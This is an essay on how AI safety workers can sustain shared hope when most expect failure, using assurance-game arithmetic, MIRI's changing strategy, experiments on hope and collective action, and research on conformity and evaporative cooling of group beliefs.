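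## Sharing a hope when most expect failure

People who disagree about the odds can still hope together, at least in groups whose members help one another. But when nearly everyone in a group expects to fail, each member also has to wonder whether the others will keep turning up.

William James described this kind of doubt in "The Will to Believe", an 1896 lecture about when people may believe something without sufficient evidence. In his example, a few robbers hold up a train full of passengers who are individually brave. The robbers succeed because they can count on one another, while each passenger fears that the first to move will be shot before anyone else joins in. James thought that if the passengers all believed the whole carriage would rise with them, each would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

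He concluded that some facts can't come about unless people believe in them first. He called the belief the passengers lacked "precursive faith in one another", and thought that every army, ship, college and athletic team depends on it. Friendship is similar, because someone who won't be friendly until they have proof that the other person likes them will probably never get it.

One trusting passenger isn't enough, because if the others don't share the belief, the passenger who stands up gets shot. Faith also helps only with facts that depend on what people do. If the robbers had a machine gun, a carriage full of trusting passengers would all stand up and be killed. James accepted this limit, since he was defending faith about "truths dependent on our personal action". Whether governments sign a treaty on AI is such a truth, but trust among the inventors of an alignment method won't make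 the method work on a superintelligence.

### When assurance is enough

The passengers face an assurance problem, since each would resist if confident enough that the others would too. Heckathorn (1996) explains that the name reflects how assurance of others' cooperation can be enough to motivate someone to cooperate. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help, because each person does best by holding back, no matter what the others do. A passenger who would prefer to stay seated while everyone else tackled the robbers is in a prisoner's dilemma, so promises of support won't persuade him to join in.

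According to Heckathorn, a group faces an assurance problem if its members strongly value taking part with others, agree on a direction, and hold back only because they won't act alone. AI safety workers often disagree on direction, since some take jobs at companies that others want to shut down.

An AI company might be racing only because its rivals are, or it might prefer to race ahead even if they slowed down. The first kind needs proof that its rivals are slowing before it will slow down too, and the second needs a penalty as well. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind they are dealing with, because both can truthfully say that their rivals haven't stopped.

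### How much trust a long shot needs

Suppose Ruth values success at 100 and would have to give up something she values at 2 to join a project. The project has a 5% chance of success if everyone joins and no chance otherwise. If she is certain that all the others will join, her joining is worth 0.05 × 100, or 5, which is more than she gives up. But if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will all join, it is worth 0.2 × 5, or 1, and she should not join. She breaks even if she thinks that chance is 40%.

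More generally, let *p* be the chance of success if everyone joins and *q* the chance that all the others join. Joining is worthwhile when 100 × *p* × *q* is greater than 2, so *q* must be greater than 0.02 ÷ *p*.

| Chance of success if everyone joins | Joining pays if the chance that all the others join is above |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 3% | 67% |
| 2% or less | No level of trust is enough |

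Nobody in the first four rows needs to be certain of the others. *5.2 Co-ordinated contributions*, a discussion of cooperation from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), makes the same point about assurance games in general. It adds that people can fail to cooperate even when each knows that the other would prefer to, because each can still be unsure what the other will do.

The lower the odds of success, the more people need to trust that others will join. At odds of 2% or less, trust can't make joining worthwhile, because even if people were certain that everyone would join, the expected benefit would be no greater than what they give up by joining.

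Members of a community can therefore have plenty of hope in one another and little hope for the outcome, or the reverse. Suppose Ruth gives the project a 5% chance of success and is 90% sure that everyone will join. For her, joining is worth 4.5. Tomas gives the same project a 25% chance but is only 5% sure that the others will join, so for him joining is worth 1.25. Ruth joins and Tomas doesn't, though he is five times as confident that the project would work.

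Large groups make this harder. If Ruth has ten colleagues who decide independently, each must be about 91% likely to join for there to be a 40% chance that they all do. If she has fifty, each must be about 98% likely to join. People who expect to fail may therefore do better in small teams, where they know one another well and a project needs fewer people to stay committed.

They could also make conditional pledges. If Ruth promises to join only if everyone else does, she loses nothing when somebody drops out. Joining is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 2%, even if she doubts that the others will agree. The passengers could similarly agree in whispers to get up on the count of three. But each would still have to trust the others to do it, so a pledge reduces the need for trust without removing it.

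### What the numbers assume

The model assumes a project needs everybody. Most projects can do without a few people, which makes them more likely to go ahead but gives each person less reason to help. Suppose Ruth's project needs nine people, and she has ten colleagues who are each 90% likely to join. About 74% of the time, it will have enough people without her. Her choice matters only if exactly eight of the others join, which happens about 19% of the time. That is below 40%, so joining a 5% project is no longer worthwhile.

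If people who believed in their group thought only about their own benefit, they would leave the work to others. This is the free-rider problem, yet people often take part anyway. Van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas (2013), in *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, explain this partly by participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution adds something to the group's effort. They found that it helps to predict who takes part, over and above belief in the group.

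The model's conclusions also depend on the assumption that the project cannot succeed unless everyone joins. If humanity might survive anyway, people should count only the difference that joining makes, and the most optimistic people are the first to leave. Ruth earlier put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 5% if the AI safety community keeps working and 1% if it stops. This four-point difference raises her threshold from 40% to 50%. Ines put the same chances at 95% and 94.9%, so for her the work is worth only 0.1, and she should stay at home even if she trusts everyone completely.

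Other assumptions are less fundamental but still make a large practical difference. If Ruth thinks survival is worth 10,000 times what she gives up by joining, instead of 50 times, her threshold at a 5% chance of success falls to 0.2%. Trust would then hardly matter, but similar arithmetic could justify almost any long shot. The model also assumes that success is the only reward and that people choose once, without talking to anyone, whereas real colleagues can watch one another turn up every week.

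### MIRI and the death of one hope

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has publicly changed its hopes several times. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described the history in its January 2024 strategy update. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

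On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and wouldn't even try very hard. People might struggle to keep working when doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", so he suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity. MIRI's researchers didn't all share his estimate. In a 2021 survey, five of them gave estimates of the danger that ranged from 66% to 98%.

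He defined dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2% earns one point, and so does raising it from 50% to about 67%, although the second improvement is more than 160 times as large in percentage points. This measure lets people feel they have achieved something when the odds are dismal, and it still ranks improvements from the same starting point in the same order as probability does.

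In the model, Yudkowsky offers a second reward for improving the odds of survival, even if everyone dies anyway. Suppose Ruth is considering a project with a 1% chance of success, which she should avoid under the original model. If she values the dignity of a real attempt at 3, joining is worth 4 when all the others join, and she should join if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they will. Her trust in the others can then affect her decision again, even though the project's odds haven't changed.

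Yudkowsky also rejected Peirce's advice to his general, which was to plan as though the position can be captured because defeat would mean ruin. He thought people who assume away one unpleasant fact go on to assume away the next. Someone whose plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is preparing for a world with a 0.8% chance of being real. He wanted people to keep working in the world they believed they were in, so that they could take advantage of any lucky surprise.

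Whether Yudkowsky's attitude counts as hope depends on the definition. He wanted humanity to survive and didn't quite rule it out, which is enough on the standard account. On Chignell's account, hopeful people also dwell on the good outcome as possible. Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on survival, which was close to advising them to work without that kind of hope.

### Playing to your outs

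In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy but disliked its name, and borrowed a different image from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to lose by less, but this almost always ends in defeat. A good player knows that defeat is likely but still works out which cards could win the game, called "outs", and plays as well as possible for the chance of drawing one.

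Ladish found the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing because it made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death. He also objected to giving up hope, because hope helped him get up in the morning and he thought it was compatible with facing grim probabilities. The disagreement resembles Meirav's lottery case, in which a couple agree about the odds but only one of them hopes. Here the two men disagree about which attitude will keep people working.

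Readers found problems with the card game analogy, since a player knows every card in the deck but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. In the discussion of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader warned that people who mistake the outs they can think of for the only ones may ruin others they haven't noticed. They may also persuade themselves that a reckless plan is the only chance left. Ladish had tried to prevent this by telling people to search for real outs before playing to any, and by saying that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work.

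Another reader doubted that the advice would work for a community. If a hundred people outside any single organisation each played to their own outs, they might work at cross-purposes. A Magic player usually has no teammates to coordinate with, but a group needs some agreement about which outs to protect, as well as the trust that James described.

There is little evidence about which slogan works better. A comment under the post mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's repeated message that every plan would fail. Several readers liked Ladish's version, but one worried that they were only relieved to hear something less depressing. People may need different slogans, as Ladish acknowledged.

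### A fight "we can win"

By the end of 2023, MIRI had found something else to hope for. Bourgon wrote in the 2024 update that this was because MIRI had even less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken its warnings better than it expected. When Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, many non-specialists reacted sensibly. Later that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

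MIRI called this "a glimmer of hope". Its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with public communication as a means to it, and it expected both to take priority over research. It still thought this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. But the book's online page *Is the situation hopeless?* answers "No" and continues, "This is a fight we can win". It calls winning "genuinely doable", though not easy. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) repeated that the situation wasn't hopeless, because superintelligence didn't exist yet and humanity could still "hit the brakes".

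These messages don't contradict each other, because the book's claim is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, not how likely anyone is to build one.

Yudkowsky's view of politics changed. In 2022 he wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He was describing companies stopping one at a time. An enforceable treaty would bind them all, so none would have to trust its rivals to stop voluntarily.

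This makes political action better suited to James's kind of faith than technical alignment was. If officials in several countries come to expect that others will support a halt, each has more reason to support it, and a halt becomes more likely, whereas believing in a proof doesn't make it correct. MIRI can therefore improve the chances of a halt partly by persuading people that one is possible. MIRI also has a practical reason to sound hopeful, because the book was meant to recruit strangers, who seldom volunteer for a lost cause, while the 2022 post addressed people who mostly worked on the problem already. The change of tone is therefore weak evidence about how the people who wrote them feel.

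Not everyone at MIRI moved all their hopes to politics. In the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart recorded her disagreement with the new strategy. She thought MIRI's research could do more good over the longer term, and that it was better to influence AI companies and build scientific agreement than to count on substantial regulation within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped hoping that today's researchers would solve alignment in time. They wanted humans to enhance their own intelligence first, so that smarter people could attempt it, and they still hoped that humanity would reach a good future with superintelligent AI.

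The results so far are mixed. MIRI reported that members of Congress found the book valuable and that its talks with policymakers had become more productive, but that nobody knew how much action would follow. Its fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million of the $4.4 million it had wanted from donors. In late 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown, MIRI announced that the global conversation about AI had begun, and gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting".

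### What experiments say about hope and action

Psychologists already knew that people are more willing to act when they think their group can achieve its goals, a belief called group efficacy. In 2018, Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren tested their suspicion that this holds only when people have some hope that change is possible at all.

Their first experiment was about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which they chose because people had little hope about it. Strengthening people's belief in group efficacy didn't make them more willing to take part in collective action. The next two experiments were about the privatisation of Britain's National Health Service and gun control in the United States. People were neither very hopeful nor very hopeless about these issues, so the researchers could vary both their hope and their belief in group efficacy. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope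 In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* reports that a stronger belief in group efficacy made Americans more willing to act on gun reform only when the researchers had also raised their hope. The British results followed the same pattern.

This fits the assurance model, which multiplies two numbers, so doubling one achieves nothing if the other is zero. The match is loose, because group efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed by acting together, not the belief that its members will take part. But it gives Ruth a reason not to treat either morale or a plausible plan as a substitute for the other.

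A year later, van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019) got a more discouraging result in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*. They ran three experiments on climate change with 1,020 Americans recruited online. Participants read a short text that described limiting warming to 2°C as either possible or nearly impossible. They then answered questions about their hope, their anger, their belief in their group, and their willingness to join collective action such as protests.

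| Experiment | People | Average hope: "possible" text | Average hope: "nearly impossible" text | Effect on willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 4.43 out of 6 | 4.16 out of 6 | None detected |
| 2 | 238 | No significant difference | No significant difference | None detected |
| 3 | 494 | 5.08 out of 7 | 4.87 out of 7 | None detected |

The effects on hope were small. In the third experiment, the text accounted for 0.9% of the variation in hope. For the first, the paper reports an effect size of .000, but its test statistic implies about 1.8%. The second took place shortly after the United States announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, and the researchers suspect that the news outweighed the effect of their text.

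Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen conclude that hope about climate change may help people manage their feelings without motivating them to solve the problem. In their first experiment, people with more hope were less willing to act than others with the same level of anger, moral conviction, identification with their cause and belief in their own contribution. The relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in the second experiment, and it disappeared in the third.

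The experiments were too weak to show that hope doesn't lead to action. In the third one, the text raised hope by about 0.19 standard deviations, and the correlation between hope and willingness to act was 0.27. Even if hope caused all of that correlation, the text would have raised willingness by only about 0.05 standard deviations (0.19 × 0.27). An experiment with 494 people can reliably detect only effects about five times that size or larger. The results do show that a paragraph of good news is a poor way to mobilise strangers.

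However, Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen mention that Katharine Greenaway and colleagues increased people's support for social change by having them think about something hopeful in their own lives. The experiment had only 58 participants, and it measured support for change, which takes less effort than working for it.

Unlike many AI safety workers, none of these participants had spent years on a cause. Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2019) come closer to that situation in *Against the odds*, which reports two studies of hope as a source of motivation when success seems unlikely. They argue that when people are personally invested in a cause, their hope rises sharply as soon as a good outcome becomes possible, even if it remains unlikely. If so, showing Ruth that a treaty that looks impossible has a 5% chance might raise her hope more than increasing a 50% chance to 55%. It wouldn't necessarily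 do as much for someone who had never cared about AI.

It also matters what people hope for. *With a little help from my friends* describes a recent meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies of hope and climate action. The link between the two was most robust for "action hope", which is hope about people's engagement with climate change, and less robust for hope about climate change in general. This is close to the distinction between hoping that colleagues will do their part and hoping that catastrophe won't happen. The meta-analysis also suggests that the short media messages common in these studies may not be good at producing action hope, so the paper looks at social support from friends instead.

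Much of this evidence is about what people say they intend to do. A better test would follow AI safety teams for a year, measure their hope in one another separately from their hope for the outcome, and record who was still working at the end. If hope in one another predicted persistence among people with a high P(doom), that would support James better than any experiment on climate change can.

### Climate scientists who expect to miss the target

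Climate scientists are perhaps the closest example of experts who keep working towards a goal most of them expect to miss. In 2024 *The Guardian* surveyed senior authors and editors of reports by the UN's climate panel. Of the 380 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century, and only 6% thought the world would keep to the 1.5°C limit.

Climate scientists can expect the world to miss the 1.5°C target without thinking their work is useless, because damage increases with each additional bit of warming. Holding warming to 2.4°C instead of 2.5°C would spare many people from floods and heat, though both are far above the target. When one target becomes unrealistic, scientists can still hope to prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming. A scientist who is 94% sure that the world will miss 1.5°C may also be almost sure that cutting emissions will help somebody.

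Limiting warming to 1.6°C would still prevent harm even though it misses the 1.5°C target, but an alignment method that almost prevents human extinction saves nobody. So AI safety workers can't treat their central goal the way climate scientists treat theirs, and a survey in which they put the chance of failure at 77% would describe a much worse situation.

Some AI safety goals are worth achieving even in part. A treaty that held for ten years and then collapsed would still give billions of people ten more years of life. A safety team that prevents a few AI-assisted attacks on hospitals has helped people whatever happens later. This is one advantage of MIRI's political hope over its earlier technical one, since even a temporary halt would be worth something, while a nearly correct proof of alignment may be worthless.

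Climate activists have also argued about whether hope helps. The campaign group Extinction Rebellion uses the slogan "hope dies, action begins". *Imaginative Hope* (2024) explains the worry behind it, that hopeful people become complacent and wait for politicians or new technology to save them. It replies that hope motivates people only when they also have suitable beliefs about what success requires and their own part in it. Someone who hopes that a sudden breakthrough in cooling the planet will solve everything has little reason to protest, and an AI researcher who hopes that the next model will turn out to be friendly likewise has little reason to act.

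### Carrying on without hope

Christopher Bobier disagrees with philosophers who think people can do without hope. *Imaginative Hope* describes his argument that hope sets the goals people deliberate about. On his view, someone who oversleeps and has no hope of reaching work on time can only consider alternatives, such as whom to call. *Imaginative Hope* accepts that people can't plan for something they consider impossible, but points out that they can believe something is possible without hoping for it. People can plan an escape they think might work without feeling any hope of it, as Red could have done in prison.

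In "Expecting Bad Luck" (2009), Lisa Tessman writes about people who know that oppression will probably go on damaging their lives. She thinks they can resist it even without hope, and that resisting expresses their continuing claim to flourish. In "Perpetual Struggle" (2019), Kathryn Norlock argues that humans will never stop doing evil to one another. She thinks people are better off knowing this than believing in steady progress, and that they can still oppose evils, help the victims and even enjoy themselves.

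Norlock's advice suits nurses, aid workers and others whose task will never end. There will always be another patient, and nobody has to cure all disease for the work to be worthwhile. The advice suits preventing extinction less well, because a catastrophe that ends everything at once isn't a perpetual struggle. Tessman's view applies more easily to extinction. Sam could think that humanity has a claim to a future and that giving up would concede that claim, even if nobody is left to know that Sam refused to give up.

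Sam could have a duty to keep working even while believing that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. It's hard to see how Sam could have a duty to change the outcome in that case, but Sam could have duties to colleagues who have planned their work around Sam's. Solidarity can also be a reason to keep working, since people often stay with a dying friend without supposing that their company will cure anything.

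Huber (2021), in *Defying democratic despair*, gives hope a larger role. Drawing on Kant, he treats it as something people psychologically need to act when they have little chance of making a difference. On this view, people avoid despair in politics by trusting their fellow citizens. Sam seems to be a counterexample, at least for a while, but Huber might still be right about most people, who lack Sam's stamina.

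The two views are also more compatible than they seem. In the assurance model, people who act from duty turn up whether or not they trust others to, which makes them easy to trust. Suppose Ruth will join a project only if there is at least a 40% chance that both of her colleagues will. She thinks each is 60% likely to join, so the chance that both will is only 36%, and she stays at home. One of the colleagues, Sam, has no hope of success but always turns up. If Ruth learns this, the chance rises to 60%, which gives her a reason to act on her own hope and join.

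## How shared moods can distort a community's judgement

Ruth may have good reason to trust Sam to turn up, but that doesn't make Sam a good judge of how dangerous AI is. People who work closely together can easily confuse these two kinds of trust. The speeches, smiles and loyalty that keep a group hopeful can also spread mistakes and despair.

### How a feeling turns into a forecast

The hopeful atmosphere Stockdale describes can spread through a room whether or not the speaker is right. Tomas, sitting at the back, may not know why his colleagues are smiling. If it is because an experiment worked, their mood is evidence about AI and he might reasonably lower his estimate of the risk, but he should not change it if they are smiling because the speaker was funny.

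A group's average estimate is most useful when its members make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, summarises earlier research on human crowds. Crowds do better than individuals when their members' errors are independent and diverse, but social influence can make people's opinions more alike and lead them to agree too soon. If Ines is too cheerful and Ruth too gloomy, their average may be about right, but averaging won't help if they share a mood.

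Deference causes a similar problem. The blog post *A potential problem with group epistemics* points out that people often learn from one another's beliefs without allowing for the evidence they already share. Suppose Tomas and two colleagues all put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. They read the same worrying paper, which justifies doubling the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. Tomas then hears that both colleagues have become more worried. If he treats this as new evidence and doubles his odds again for each of them, he reaches 8 to 3, or 73%. He could make the same mistake with a reassuring paper that justified halving the original odds, and drop to 4% instead of 14%.

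Conformity distorts a community's judgement more when everyone defers to the same person. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes an earlier model in which people state opinions partly to match their neighbours'. When everyone is connected to one central figure, their stated opinions are particularly uninformative. Many AI safety workers read the same few writers, so a hundred similar forum comments may contain little more information than one.

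### Why doubters keep quiet

In a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, participants had to either go along with a group's obviously wrong judgement or contradict it in public. Weatherall and O'Connor report that participants went along with the group about 30% of the time. Most answers were therefore honest, but the right answer was easy to see. P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, has no such obvious answer, so it is easier for people to doubt their own estimates of it.

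Weatherall and O'Connor's own model is about what people do rather than what they say. One of their examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna. About 10% of patients in his clinic were dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the midwives' clinic next door. In 1847 he made student doctors wash their hands, and the death rate fell sharply, but other physicians rejected the practice.

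In the model, a physician scores each option by adding its expected success rate to

*k* × (colleagues who choose it − colleagues who don't),

where *k* is how much the physician values matching one colleague. Suppose a physician has five colleagues, none of whom wash their hands, and *k* is 0.01. She believes that 97% of patients survive if she washes her hands and 90% if she doesn't. Washing scores 0.97 − 0.05, or 0.92, and not washing scores 0.90 + 0.05, or 0.95. So she doesn't wash her hands, even though she believes it would save lives.

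When a scientist goes along with her colleagues instead of using the method she thinks is better, they never see the results that might have changed their minds. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, conformity generally made it harder for a community to reach an accurate consensus, and sometimes left it permanently divided, even though the scientists shared all their data honestly. An alignment researcher who privately favours an unfashionable method may likewise work on a fashionable one, and nobody will find out whether the other method works.

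### When people leave

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, suggested that after a shock, the members of a group with the most doubts leave first. The remaining members are then more fervent on average, even if none of them has changed. They may then become more extreme, because the people who restrained them have gone. The title refers to a way physicists cool a cloud of atoms, by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

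Despair can lower a group's average estimate of risk by driving out its most pessimistic members. Suppose Ines puts the risk at 5%, Tomas at 25%, and Ruth and Sam at 95% each. Their average is 55%. If Ruth and Sam resign in despair, the average falls to 15%, though nobody has changed their mind and AI is no safer. Tomas, who used to be more optimistic than average, is now the most pessimistic person in the group. If he starts to wonder whether he is too gloomy and moves his estimate towards Ines's, the average will fall further.

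If Ines and Tomas left instead, the average would rise to 95%. The average can also hide the loss of members. Suppose Ines, who sees the least danger, leaves because she thinks the problem is nearly solved, and Sam leaves because he thinks it is hopeless. The average of the other two is 60%, close to where it started, even though the group has lost both Ines's optimism and Sam's pessimism.

This arithmetic doesn't establish whether doubters really do leave first. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why cults often seem more fervent after a prophecy fails, but they may not be. One of his examples came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study of a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood in December 1954. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed documents to show that the leader recanted and the group dissolved. One of the psychologists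 studying the group had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Yudkowsky also mentioned the Jehovah's Witnesses, but Kelly cites two studies that found failed prophecies made them less active in seeking converts.

In December 2022, *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* applied Yudkowsky's idea to effective altruism. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had just collapsed. One reader replied that the theory's only empirical support was the three anecdotes in Yudkowsky's post. Another thought the movement was most likely to lose people who cared deeply about transparency and evidence, and that these were some of its most committed members.

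Slightly better evidence comes from a website where people published others' private information. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) describes a study of an attempt to shut the site down. The attempt mainly affected casual users, not the core members, and the new users who arrived were more toxic. This fits Yudkowsky's theory, though an AI safety forum is a very different place. Who leaves probably depends on the shock. A failed safety method might drive out people who were already close to despair, while a scandal might drive out the most principled.

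### Why disagreement needs to last

According to *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), people who expect an argument give reasons and search for evidence to support their side, so the group ends up with more evidence to share. Groups that disagree also do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing whether a rule is true.

Medical researchers once agreed too early about the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that bacteria couldn't live in the human stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. But he had used a stain that doesn't show the ulcer-causing bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory only in the 1980s, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. The field would have done better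 if more researchers had ignored the 1954 study, though those who trusted it weren't foolish.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, including people's reluctance to change course, errors in communication, and networks with few connections between people, do so by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer. This diversity should be temporary, because nobody benefits if doctors never stop disagreeing about ulcers. A community that expects AGI by 2033 also can't spend thirty years exploring every theory. Yudkowsky mentions the view of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, that scientists make real progress only once they share enough assumptions to stop explaining themselves to outsiders.

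One person can also keep rival theories in mind. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists choosing between two theories of burning. The older theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and should get lighter, while the newer one held that they combine with oxygen and can get heavier. Eight agents measured the gas that burning things took up, which both theories predicted equally well, and eight measured the change in weight. When the agents shared only each theory's predictions, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the weight group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

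Hallgren and colleagues also simulated agents with only one theory each. When the evidence changed, these agents adjusted their numbers, but nothing showed them that they needed a new explanation. By analogy, Ines and Ruth would learn more by discussing how well their evidence supports each theory of the danger than by comparing their P(doom) estimates.

Some useful disagreement may never reach the community. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compares academics' suspicion of the field to their suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who feel this way are unlikely to come to a meeting and explain their objections.

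### Pressure towards gloom

A community that exists because of a danger may put more pressure on people who think the danger is small than on people who think it is overwhelming. The forum post *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that people would solve alignment by default, without making it their main priority. Whenever he said so, others asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he should keep working anyway because of the other 1%.

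A 1% chance of human extinction is certainly worth preventing, but another problem may deserve the researcher's time more if he thinks the risk is that low. Suppose his work would remove a thousandth of whatever risk there is. That is 0.05 percentage points if he thinks the risk is 50%, and 0.001 points, fifty times less, if he thinks it is 1%. The post suggests several other problems, including how society can use powerful AI responsibly and how to avoid mistreating AI systems if they turn out to be sentient. It says people should be "socially-allowed to step back from pushing the boulder".

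Colleagues could use the same argument to tell Sam to keep working for the sake of a 5% chance of survival. If people must carry on both when disaster is very unlikely and when it is nearly certain, no evidence about how likely disaster is could justify stopping.

The researcher's colleagues had reason to question his confidence. One reply to the post called his view a minority opinion, and the writer agreed that being more than 99% sure seemed wrong. But the colleagues could have questioned his confidence without urging him to stay. The story is also second-hand, so it's hard to know whether they were pressing him or just curious.

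*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from about June 2025, argues that the rationalist community lost a vision it once shared and never replaced it. The writer, who joined in 2011, remembers a shared excitement about helping people become saner and more capable. Now, the post says, people in the community agree only about what they want to avoid. It suggests that some of them may be expressing very early childhood pain as fear of AI. On this account, they confirm one another's fears when they meet. This feels a little like comfort but isn't, so they describe the danger in ever darker terms.

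The post proposes that people should pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025. It compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level.

The writer admits that the theory about childhood may be wrong and would be hard to disprove. Even if it is true, people can exaggerate a real danger, and the writer thinks this danger is real. The first reply also disputed the date. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2032–2037, so a quiet 2028 wouldn't prove them wrong. The summit survey's median date of 2033 supports this reply. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, 2028 also seems unlikely to feel much like 2025.

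Still, it's a good idea for a group to decide in advance what would change its mind. It could do this better by choosing events it can check, such as whether a particular safety method works on the next generation of models, than by asking how the situation feels.

These posts describe two people's experiences, and other members' may have been very different. The wide range of estimates in the summit survey suggests that any pressure towards gloom hasn't made everyone gloomy. But that pressure may affect what people say in public more than what they write in a survey.

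### Hope that suits the powerful

Stockdale, whose book is about hope under oppression, warns that politicians and corporations can exploit hope. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they may use it to keep power or sell products, and people who accept that hope may stop fighting for change.

Lauren Berlant, an American literary theorist, made a related criticism in *Cruel Optimism* (2011). Berlant used "optimism" to mean an attachment to something that seems to promise a better life, not a forecast that things will go well. Such an attachment is cruel when the thing people want is an obstacle to their flourishing. Berlant's examples included job security and upward mobility, which many people in the United States and Europe kept pursuing after those goals had become unrealistic.

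Neither of them was writing about AI companies, so applying their ideas to these companies is an inference. A researcher's attachment to a job at such a company might be cruel in Berlant's sense if they took the job to make AI safe but their work mainly helped the company race. Nadia thinks this is true of Tomas, but he disagrees. The concept describes what would be wrong with his position if she were right, but they still have to find out whether his work raises or lowers the risk.

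Hopeful statements alone would be weak evidence that a company was using hope to quiet opposition, since most organisations make them. It would be more suspicious if the company cited its safety work as a reason not to regulate it, or sounded just as confident while weakening its promises. Punishing employees who published bad news would be stronger evidence, and internal messages about using hope to prevent protests would be the strongest.

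There is some weaker evidence that a desire for profit or status distorts judgement at Anthropic. The company has loosened its safety policy, and the signatories of the November statement accuse it of lobbying for its own interests. But a company might also loosen a policy because it fears falling behind a less careful rival. *Have we already lost?* says that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If people's thinking there is distorted, few equally skilled people elsewhere can correct them. Departures could make this worse, because if a company's most worried employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did, the average estimate of the risk among those who stay will fall.

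There are also good reasons to put some hope in the companies' safety work. Safety researchers need to study the most capable models, which the companies have. *Have we already lost?* notes that people would concentrate talent in one company if they wanted a careful developer to get far enough ahead to use safer methods. The companies also haven't kept all their employees quiet. Hundreds of them signed the July letter, and Evan Hubinger still leads alignment work at Anthropic after warning publicly about extinction. Critics reply that frank warnings can also improve a company's reputation. That may be true, but anyone who treats both silence and candour as proof of manipulation is no longer judging by the evidence.

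It helps to hope for something more specific than a company's success. Ruth can oppose Anthropic's lobbying and still hope that one of its teams finds a way to detect deception in AI systems. Stockdale defends bitterness, partly because it draws people's attention to institutions they have good reason to have lost hope in. A community that allowed only hopeful feelings would lose that warning.

### What might help

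The remedy with the best support is for groups to collect estimates privately before anyone discusses them, as the summit organisers did by surveying attendees before the event. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor describe a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which following the majority often makes people more accurate, because each of them starts with private evidence.

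Private answers won't be independent if everybody has read the same forum posts. People also need to discuss their reasons afterwards, because the agents who measured gas in the simulation would have kept believing in phlogiston if the others hadn't shared their support for oxygen. A group could therefore collect estimates, discuss them, and collect them again.

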